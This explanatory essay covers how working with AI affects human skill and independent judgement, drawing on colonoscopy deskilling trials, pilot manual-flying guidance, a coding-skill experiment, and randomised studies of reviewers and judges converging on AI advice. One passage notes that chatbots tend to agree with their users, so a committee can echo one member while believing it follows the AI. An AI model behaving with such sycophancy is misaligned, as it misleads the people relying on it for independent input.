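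At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI in a trial where the date determined whether doctors had its help, and the equipment switched it on or off automatically. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations without AI from the three months or so before it arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

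Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the clinics removed it. They found no significant loss or gain of skill between the first phase and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
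| Examinations without AI | On AI-free days, while doctors used AI on other days | After AI use had ended |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
| Rate without AI, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

### Why the results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a habit of relying on the AI may have worn off in Norway. A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so AI remained in use throughout. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI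 did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over three years could hide some loss of skill.

The measure may matter more than the timing. The Norwegian figures exclude polyps smaller than 5 mm, and many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny. If working with AI made doctors worse only at spotting tiny growths, the Norwegian study would have missed it. The Polish data give this idea some support. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that chance could explain, while the number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06. But the doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas before AI and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

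The patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

One Polish result is hard to explain by deskilling alone. In the months after AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The same AI system had raised detection by about a fifth in a trial elsewhere, so the rate should have been about 34% if the patients and doctors had not changed. The doctors may have become worse even with the AI's help, or the AI may have done little in these centres. The new patients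 may also have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the fall in unaided detection was not due to a loss of skill.

The fall was also oddly fast for a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience were unlikely to change much in three months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same argument, they were unlikely to lose a skill that fast. A drop in attention on AI-free days is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The doctors' limited exposure to AI also makes a loss of skill less likely. A Polish doctor did on average about 39 of the AI-assisted examinations in the analysis, plus some of those left out, while an experienced Norwegian doctor did about 180 and showed no clear loss.

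In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading. Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The Polish data cannot confirm this because they don't include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is mostly due to who did the examinations. Three of the seven, who had low rates from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. The other four barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. The three fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but they did so few examinations that chance could easily explain it. The inexperienced group's final-phase patients were also older, and fewer of them had inflammatory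 bowel disease, in which doctors find fewer polyps. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change.

For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with a change ranging from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Polish result is compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so a real loss of two to five points would fit both studies. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish study. Sánchez classed that evidence as a "signal", the label for findings from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

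### What one doctor's results can show

Even if the Polish fall was real, a hospital could not have used it to pick out the doctors who had got worse. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a measured change, is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examinations. For all 19 doctors together, it is about 2.3 percentage points, so a fall of six points stands out. But the average doctor did only about 42 AI-free examinations before and 34 after, which gives a standard error of about 10 points.

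With a standard error that large, more than a quarter of doctors whose skill had not changed would show a fall of six points or more. If all 19 had truly got worse by six points, about five would still have recorded a rise, close to the four who did in the study. Budzyń and colleagues warn that they had too few examinations to assess individuals reliably.

The Norwegian table of individual results shows how easily chance could make a doctor look deskilled. Pedersen and colleagues count three of the seven inexperienced doctors as "deskilled". One of them found polyps in 22 of 96 patients at first and in 3 of 17 at the end. Finding polyps in one more patient would have put this doctor slightly above the starting rate. Chance remains a plausible explanation even with more examinations. One experienced doctor found polyps in 78 of 216 examinations at first and in 74 of 260 at the end, a fall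 of 7.6 percentage points. Among 13 doctors whose skill had not changed, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one fall that unlikely.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's AI-free examinations from before and 820 from after, more than all 19 Polish doctors did together in either period. A supervisor can therefore use live cases to tell whether a department is losing skill, but rarely to tell which doctors are.

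### Flying by hand

Airlines have worried about deskilling for much longer than hospitals have. Automatic systems now do much of the flying, and unused skill decays, as Bainbridge argued. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's (2016) research on airline pilots as evidence that too much automation has weakened manual flying skill. According to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety notice on manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017.

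*Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's current guidance, states that each pilot is responsible for being fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, including the pilot who is only monitoring. The FAA asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, so that pilots stay proficient. It also warns that a policy about automation alone can shift responsibility for the flight from the pilots to the automatic system. The FAA based this non-binding guidance on accidents and incidents in which poor control of the flight path played a part.

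Pilots keep their skill by flying by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, rather than waiting for the automation to fail. A hospital or insurer could do something similar. A claims office, for example, could schedule AI-free work for quiet weeks, though it would learn little about how its handlers cope on a busy day.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the loss of competence that someone already had. A new recruit who has worked with AI from the first day may never have gained that competence. Her unaided score could be low but stable, and she would pass a test that looks only for falling scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that we can learn far more from the data now available on AI use about how people use the skills they have than about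 whether newcomers acquire any.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors are a possible case. With AI, they found polyps of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. After the AI was removed, their adjusted rate was about the same as at the start, some 17 months earlier on average, so the gain had not carried over to their unaided work. They might have improved more over those months if they had never used AI, or they might already have reached a plateau, as trainees in another study did after about 300 colonoscopies. We can't tell which from the Norwegian study, because it had no comparison group that never used AI.

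In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short programming tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A random half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library and on reading and debugging code that used it.

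The developers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. People who review AI-written code need to be able to debug. The gap appeared at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so experience does not guarantee that someone will learn a new tool properly while using AI.

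Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the AI. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. But a supervisor who looked only at the finished code could not have told the two groups apart.

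The quiz came straight after a session of about half an hour, so it measured initial learning and is weak evidence of skill months later. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because users of agents spend less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this.

A supervisor can detect lost skill by comparing a person's unaided score with their own earlier score. To detect that newcomers never formed a skill, the supervisor has to compare them with people at the same stage who learned without AI, such as an earlier intake who took the same test.

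### Designing an AI-free test

Baseline skill has to be measured before the AI is in daily use, because nobody can measure it afterward. The US veterans' health system had national records to draw on for this. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The system then decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, still regards deskilling as an open question. Once every facility has AI, none can serve as a comparison, so only examinations without AI can answer it.

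Once the AI is in use, the supervisor needs to give reviewers AI-free cases at regular intervals. The supervisor should pick these cases at random, since reviewers who choose for themselves will pick easy ones. The Polish centres' arrangement was good because the date determined which cases had no AI, and the equipment switched it on or off. Office workers are harder to keep away from AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, 35% and then about 25% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. If a test only switches off the company's own system, a claims handler could still use a chatbot on her phone.

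Having people work without AI on live cases can also harm those the cases concern. If AI adds about four percentage points to adenoma detection, as in the veterans' facilities, doctors working without it will find adenomas in about four fewer patients per 100 examinations. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that many studies of routine practice found no benefit from AI, so the harm may be smaller elsewhere. Testing on paperwork need not cause harm, because the AI can check the file after the handler has decided.

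Testing doctors on old cases with settled answers avoids the harm and gives more information per case. Roughly three in four colonoscopies in the Polish study found no adenoma, and those examinations reveal little about a doctor's skill. A hospital could instead show doctors recordings that each contain an adenoma. If a doctor who used to spot 80% of them now spots 63%, the same proportional loss as in Poland, about 110 recordings before and 110 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the decline, compared with about 820 live examinations in each period. As with planted errors, the hospital would also have to mix in recordings without adenomas to count false alarms. Recordings test whether a doctor recognises an adenoma on the screen, but not whether the doctor can steer the camera to where it is visible.

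The result of a skill test can depend on what it measures. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors without AI found more of the larger adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, as doctors with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so another possible explanation is that patients with more serious disease were more often examined without AI. Either way, a hospital that tracked only the adenoma detection rate would have missed the difference. Similarly, an insurer that tested its handlers only on how many claims they assess correctly could miss a decline in how well they assess the few large or fraudulent claims that cost it most.

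Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. If a department's unaided results drop while its results with AI hold steady, its staff are probably relying on the AI. If both drop, as they may have done in Poland, the supervisor should look first at the cases and the workload.

If unaided scores fall, the supervisor should first test again with similar cases and, if possible, a group that has not used the AI. If the fall persists, the supervisor can arrange some weeks of AI-free practice and then retest. Scores that recover quickly suggest that people had stopped paying attention or were out of practice, and regular AI-free days may then be enough. Scores that stay low suggest a deeper loss of skill, and people then need training. Because individual results are so uncertain, it makes sense to offer the practice to the whole department and keep the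 scores out of appraisals.

Reviewers should get no warm-up before their first AI-free cases, because an outage would give them no time for one. Their first results then show how they would cope if the system failed. Results after several weeks of such cases reflect how much skill they can recover.

### Skills that people may no longer need

People often lose skills, and sometimes this does no harm. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and argue that shifting attention between tasks becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Dominitz makes a similar point about blind-spot indicators in cars. Drivers may come to depend on them and have more accidents without them, but the indicators may also prevent accidents.

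If a deskilled doctor with AI finds more cancers than the doctor ever found alone, patients are better off, and insisting on the old skill for its own sake would lead to more deaths. The Polish figures don't show such a gain, since doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same doctors had before AI was introduced. The American figures show more adenomas found with AI, but no significant difference in cancers.

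The calculator comparison applies to people who use a tool, but not to people whose job is to check it. An accountant doesn't have to verify long division, because calculators almost never get it wrong. A reviewer is there because the AI does make mistakes, so she needs the skill to recognise them even if the system never has an outage.

People who work with AI don't need to keep all of their unaided skills. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors, and they expect that remembering the details of a command will matter less as tools improve. They tested debugging, reading and understanding, which a reviewer uses to judge whether code works. An organisation can go through a job in the same way and test only the skills somebody would need to notice a wrong output or to keep the service running without the AI.

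An organisation may also decide that the AI is now so much better than its staff that their checks add nothing. It then depends on blind checks of random cases to catch the AI's errors, and it has to make sure future checkers learn the work without the AI.

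## Measuring convergence onto the machine's output

Planted errors and AI-free cases test one reviewer at a time, and every reviewer may pass while the office's judgements as a whole change. Convergence is the movement of different people's judgements towards the AI's output, and so towards one another. A single decision can't show this, so a supervisor has to compare people with one another or with their own earlier work. An adjuster who values a damaged roof at €9,000 when the AI has suggested €9,100 may have reached that figure on her own. But suppose ten adjusters used to value such roofs at anything from €7,000 to €12,000 and now all land within €200 of the AI. The AI has very probably influenced them, though they may also be closer to the true cost than before.

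### A second reader who adds less

Some organisations have two people judge the same case separately, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Take two reviewers of yes/no cases who are each right 85% of the time and whose errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake makes the other's no more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

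The person and the machine agree in 74.5% of cases and are both wrong in 2.25%. They disagree in 25.5%, so the office knows to review those cases.

Now give both of them an AI that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. Each copies it in nine cases out of ten, picked at random, and judges the tenth alone. Each reviewer's accuracy becomes 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 89.5%, so both have improved. When the AI is right, each of them is wrong only 1.5% of the time. When it is wrong, each is wrong 91.5% of the time, and mostly on the same cases:

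both wrong = 0.9 × 0.015² + 0.1 × 0.915² ≈ 0.084

| | No AI | Both copy the AI nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is right | 85% | 89.5% |
| The two agree | 74.5% | about 96% |
| Both are wrong | 2.25% | about 8.4% |
| Share of the first reviewer's errors that the second contradicts | 85% | about 20% |

Suppose a third colleague, who works without the AI and is also right 85% of the time, settles every disagreement. The office then gets 6.1% of cases wrong when the two reviewers work without the AI and 9.0% when they use it. The office makes more errors even though each reviewer is more accurate, because the second reviewer now contradicts so few of the first reviewer's errors.

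When only one of the two reviewers uses the AI and the third colleague still settles disagreements, the error rate falls to 4.9%, lower than when both reviewers use it or neither does. Offices should therefore consider having the second reader work without the AI, at least where two people already read each case.

### What a high agreement rate can mean

Two reviewers would also agree about 96% of the time if they worked independently and were each right in about 98% of cases. They would then both be wrong in roughly one case in 2,000, compared with one in 12 for the pair who copy. A supervisor who sees agreement rise from 75% to 96% can't tell from that alone whether the AI has made people excellent at the job or led them to copy it.

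The supervisor can tell from the errors whether the reviewers are copying the AI or working independently, but this requires some cases with known answers. In the example, both reviewers are wrong in 84% of the cases where the AI is wrong. Two people working independently with 85% accuracy would both be wrong in about 2% of those cases. Ten planted errors, each shown to both reviewers, are enough to distinguish rates this far apart, because the copying pair would miss about eight together and the independent pair would usually miss none together.

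Reviewers share some errors even without AI, because some cases are misleading. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and each reviewer errs on 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. Each reviewer is wrong 15% of the time overall, but two reviewers are both wrong on 6.25% of cases, nearly three times the 2.25% expected if their errors were independent. The AI probably makes many of its own mistakes on the same hard cases. A raw count of shared errors will therefore overstate copying, so the supervisor should compare it with the count for pairs of reviewers who handled the same cases without the AI.

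When there are more than two possible answers, it also helps to look at which wrong answer people choose. Two radiologists who each put a mammogram in the wrong category may both have found it hard to read. If they keep picking the same wrong category as the software, they are more likely to be copying it.

### Screening 48 health projects

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied screening at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. Two screeners normally read each application separately and meet only if they disagree. In the experiment, 228 people (72 staff and judges connected with the competition, and 156 students and recent graduates) decided whether to pass or fail 48 real applications to a health challenge, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each. Every screener worked under two of three conditions: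 no AI, a pass/fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Applications that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The AI passed 42%, so screeners became stricter as they moved towards it. Showing them its rationale increased this shift only a little on average, but considerably on matters of opinion, such as whether an application deserved an outside reviewer's time. When the AI recommended rejection on such grounds, screeners rejected more often than they did without AI, by 20.3 percentage points if they saw only the recommendation and 31.8 points if they also saw the rationale. On factual grounds, such as the lack of a prototype, the rationale made no detectable difference. People connected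 with the competition moved about as far towards the AI as the students did.

Some of the AI's strictness came from a threshold the researchers set. GPT-4 produced a confidence figure for each criterion, and the researchers required 75% for a pass because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. Lane and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a lower one, the AI would have passed more applications, and the screeners would presumably have become less strict. Staff who use such a tool may therefore converge on whatever threshold someone chose for it.

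Whether the screeners were right to move toward the AI's recommendation depends on the quality of the projects they picked, and the published versions of the study differ on this. In the first, outside judges rated the choices of people who saw only the recommendation above those of people who worked alone or also saw a rationale. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups chose better than people working alone, and that the rationales brought no further gain. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a revision in which rationales led screeners to reject more projects that an expert panel would have kept. In all three accounts, the recommendation alone improved people's choices, and adding a rationale made them follow the AI more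 without choosing better. So people probably learned something true about the applications from the recommendation, and the extra convergence that the rationales produced was persuasion.

Screeners who clicked around an application more were more likely to overrule a factual rejection from the AI that came with a rationale. Either they found counter-evidence while clicking, or they already disagreed and went looking for some.

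Moving towards the AI did not always make the screeners agree more with each other. Screeners working alone passed 76% of the applications that the AI recommended rejecting on matters of opinion. With the AI's rationale, they passed about 45%. If every such application had the same chance of passing, two screeners picked at random would agree about 64% of the time when working alone, but only about half the time with the rationale. Agreement fell because the AI swayed only some of the screeners. Had it swayed nearly all of them, agreement would have risen again, around the opposite answer. A supervisor who tracks only how often reviewers agree with each other could mistake growing disagreement after an AI is introduced for independent thinking. Tracking how often each reviewer agrees with the AI avoids this mistake.

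### Converging on confidence and on ideas

Reviewers can also converge on the machine's level of confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that the effect persisted when they later decided alone. When two people work together, each tends to shift a little towards the other, but here only the people shifted. Different ways of dividing the decision between person and AI made no significant difference, and the researchers suspect that people simply imitate the confidence they see. Telling participants straight away whether they had been right weakened the effect.

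This matters to any office that uses confidence to route its work. If reviewers refer a claim upwards when they feel unsure, and the AI displays 95% confidence in a claim it has misread, both reviewers may feel sure and neither will refer it. Two colleagues who settle a disagreement by asking who is more certain may only be learning who remembers the AI's number better. A supervisor can check for this by comparing each reviewer's stated confidence on AI-free cases with how often she is right. Because the effect outlasts the collaboration, her confidence on those cases may still be influenced by the AI, so ratings from before the AI was introduced are a better baseline.

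Writing and invention have no right answer to converge on, so the evidence there concerns variety. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which writers given a language model produced less diverse ideas and drifted towards similar phrasing, even after the researchers had removed the model. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of AI in product development, cites Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their collective output less diverse. An editor who reads one story at a time would notice the improvement but not the loss of variety.

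The narrowing can also happen before anyone forms an opinion. *Innovating with Generative AI* points out that a summary of customer feedback weighted by frequency tends to hide rare signals, which may be the important ones. If everyone in a product team reads the same AI summary instead of the complaints, they will all miss the same unusual fault, although the AI recommended nothing and each of them judged freely. An override log won't detect this because there was nothing to override. One member of the team can check for it with little effort by reading a random sample of the original complaints.

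### Who moves towards whom in a group

People who discuss a case with each other converge without any AI, so a supervisor who sees a committee's opinions narrow needs some way of telling where they went. For decisions about amounts, the centre of the group's answers helps as much as their spread. Suppose each member gives the AI's figure the same weight w, in the sense of the weight of advice described earlier:

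final answer = (1 − w) × first answer + w × AI's answer

If each person moves a share w of the way to the AI's answer, the spread of the group's answers shrinks to (1 − w) of what it was, and the average also moves a share w of the way to the AI's answer. Three adjusters put a repair at €3,000, €4,000 and €5,000, and the AI says €7,000. With w = 0.5, they end at €5,000, €5,500 and €6,000. The gap between highest and lowest has halved, from €2,000 to €1,000, and the average has risen from €4,000 to €5,500. If they had talked only to one another, and each had moved halfway to their own average, they would have ended at €3,500, €4,000 and €4,500. The gap would still have halved, but the average would have stayed at €4,000.

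One case proves little, since a colleague's good argument can also shift the group's average. Over a few dozen cases, the supervisor can see whether the average follows the AI's figure both when it is high and when it is low. Group members also differ in how much weight they give the AI. If one member copies it and the others ignore it, the average will shift and the spread of estimates may widen.

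An AI that issues a fixed score can't move towards the group, so any convergence comes from the people. A chatbot, though, tends to agree with its user. If one committee member types the questions, the chatbot may repeat her opinion, and the others then converge on her view while believing that they are following the AI.

Companies may also replace some of the group with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in teams, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. One person with AI may therefore be able to do a team's work on a single product, but if the company replaces twenty teams with twenty individuals who all use the same model, their proposals may share blind spots that the teams' proposals would not have shared.

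Measuring convergence requires comparing the proposals with each other and counting how many different ideas there are. It helps to include a few proposals that the AI produces by itself from the same brief. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), teams that had AI while they searched for ideas got higher creativity scores than teams that had it only later, while choosing among them, whether people or language models did the scoring. But scoring each proposal separately doesn't show whether one team's ideas resemble another's.

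### Withholding the advice at random

Comparing an office's decisions before and after it adopts an AI doesn't separate the AI's influence from other changes, such as new staff or easier cases. A supervisor can separate them by having the system produce a recommendation for every case but show it to the reviewer in only a random subset. Apart from the visible advice, the two groups of cases then differ only by chance. If reviewers match the AI more often when they see its advice, the difference is the AI's influence.

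*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used this design in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit as bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new offence, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court employees calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which were coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

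Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases.

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge would have matched the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing it. An auditor who had only the 75.5% agreement rate might have attributed most of those decisions to the tool, when it accounted for 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Showing the recommendation removed almost a fifth of the disagreements, which is roughly equivalent to the switch fraction but covers the whole set of cases.

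An AI can change who gets which decision without changing the totals. The share of people who had to post bail hardly changed, because the judge moved towards the tool in both directions, requiring bail from some people she would otherwise have released and releasing others she would have required to post it. Imai and colleagues therefore found little overall effect on decisions, but they found hints that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky.

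A second trial, in four Utah counties, tested a tool that was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges required cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases when they couldn't see the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they could. The Utah judges worked from paper files alone, with no hearing, which might have made them rely on the tool more, but they still overruled most of its recommendations to release. The tool in Wisconsin pulled towards bail more often than towards release, and the one in Utah pulled towards release, but both moved decisions by only a few percentage points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on such tools, likewise concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

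The screeners at MIT Solve moved by about 20 points. They had two and a half minutes, unfamiliar applications and a tool that assessed the whole text, while the judges were doing their normal job and had information that the tool lacked. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a supervisor shouldn't assume a figure for the AI's influence in one workplace applies to another.

### Did the influence improve the decisions?

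Agreement says nothing about whether the judge decided better with the tool, and outcomes are hard to use because they are partly invisible. If she requires bail from someone, nobody will know what that person would have done after an unconditional release. Random withholding gets around part of the problem. Count two sorts of mistake, releasing a person who goes on to offend and requiring bail from a person who would not have offended. The two groups contain, apart from chance, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. So if the judge releases more of them in one group, she must be wrongly requiring bail from fewer of them there. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the unknown share cancels out in the subtraction:

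change in mistakes = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and did not offend)

This also assumes that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the score, so the score can affect behaviour only through the decision. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts for new offences, the first share fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%, and the second rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. The judge's error rate was therefore about two points lower with the score. Chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points in either direction, so the data can't establish an improvement or rule out a moderate one. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy, and the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge. Her overruling it in a quarter of cases looks like sound judgement, and a supervisor who had pressed her to agree more would probably have made the court's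 decisions worse.

### Using the design in an ordinary office

The reviewer from the opening calculation, who copies the AI nine times in ten, would match it in about 98% of cases with the advice on screen and 78% with it hidden. If she handles 1,000 claims a month and the system hides the advice on 100 of them, that 20-point gap will be obvious within a month, because chance would move the 78% figure by only about eight points either way. It took nearly 1,900 cases to establish an influence as small as the judge's. The AI can still check those 100 claims after she decides.

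The design works less well over time if the reviewer learns to judge cases as the AI does, because she will then agree with it even when its output is hidden. The gap between her agreement in shown and hidden cases shrinks, so the AI appears to have less influence when it has more. Supervisors can detect this by tracking agreement in the hidden cases over the years. If it rises while the AI's accuracy and the mix of cases stay the same, the reviewer is changing. She may be improving her judgment or absorbing the AI's mistakes, and only cases with known answers can show which.

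Most offices give each case to one person, so supervisors can't compare how different reviewers judge the same case. A supervisor can get round this by giving several reviewers the same set of old cases whose answers are settled. Five reviewers who each judge 30 cases at ten minutes a case need 25 hours in total. If the supervisor shows the AI's advice on each case to only some of the reviewers, and a few pieces of advice are wrong, the same exercise yields several indicators.

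| Indicator | What it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of judgements before and after the AI | Several people's answers to the same cases | Discussion narrows the spread too, and a partly persuasive AI can widen it |
| Agreement between reviewers where the AI was wrong | Known answers | Some cases mislead everybody |
| Errors that reviewers share | Known answers, and pairs who work without the AI | Few errors in a small set |
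| Distance between first and final answers | A first answer that the reviewer records before seeing the AI's | First answers may already have drifted towards the AI |
| Agreement with the AI when its advice is shown and when it is hidden | Random withholding | Reviewers learn to imitate the AI |

If reviewers' answers change little after they see the AI's advice, the AI may have little influence on them, or they may have come to think like it. A supervisor can look for such a shift by having reviewers judge the same old cases before the AI is introduced and again each year without its advice, then comparing their answers.

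## Surveys, interviews and records of conversations with AI

Asking reviewers questions takes much less of their time than withholding advice, planting errors or circulating old cases. But people misremember what they checked and misjudge how much an AI has influenced them, so a supervisor can't rely on their answers to tell whether they are still deciding. Reviewers may be better at explaining why they check less than they used to, which a log rarely shows.

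### Office workers on thinking less

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Respondents described up to three real tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples. The researchers asked whether they had thought critically during each task, giving as examples checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task and in their ability to judge the AI's output.

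Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, and less often when they were more confident in the AI. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't). Someone with a 60% chance of reporting it at a confidence of 3 would have about a 43% chance at 4 and 27% at 5. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%. People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the model included their confidence in it for the task at hand, so a supervisor should ask how confident people are in the AI for particular tasks, rather than how much they trust AI in general.

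Respondents also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. Evaluation, the activity closest to a reviewer's job, took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples and more in 16%. The more confident people were in the AI, the greater the reduction in effort they reported.

When someone saves effort by using AI, it may have helped her think, she may have left the thinking to it, or she may have thought less. Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused an easier task with less critical thinking. The survey also did not establish whether the AI's answers were right, and someone who no longer checks a tool that has always corrected her grammar properly may be making a sensible choice. The link the survey found is only a correlation, in a sample recruited online in which 72% were under 35.

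The reasons people gave for not thinking critically are more useful to a supervisor. Of the 319 respondents, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 lacked time. Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject. A sales representative with a daily quota wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". A woman who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left the checking to another part of her team, which works only if that team knows nobody has checked before them. Their records might all show the same quick acceptances, but a lower quota would help the sales representative and not someone who can't judge the answer.

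Microsoft Research summarises the survey on its blog as showing that people may review less critically when stakes seem low and more thoroughly when stakes are higher. This protects important decisions only if people recognise which cases matter. Lee and colleagues add Bainbridge's point that someone who exercises judgement only on the important cases gets little practice for them.

### Developers on their shortcuts

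Interviews can show in more detail than ratings how someone checks an AI's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues spent about an hour with each of 17 developers in July and August 2025 and had them explain what overseeing a coding agent meant to them. Most said they never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. When reviewing the result, several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Others skimmed its summaries or were reassured when two different agents gave similar answers.

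One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A log would record a thorough review, but the developer admitted they couldn't judge Go code. Planted errors would also reveal this, but a supervisor would first have to suspect a problem with that developer on that project. A short conversation might be enough to raise the suspicion.

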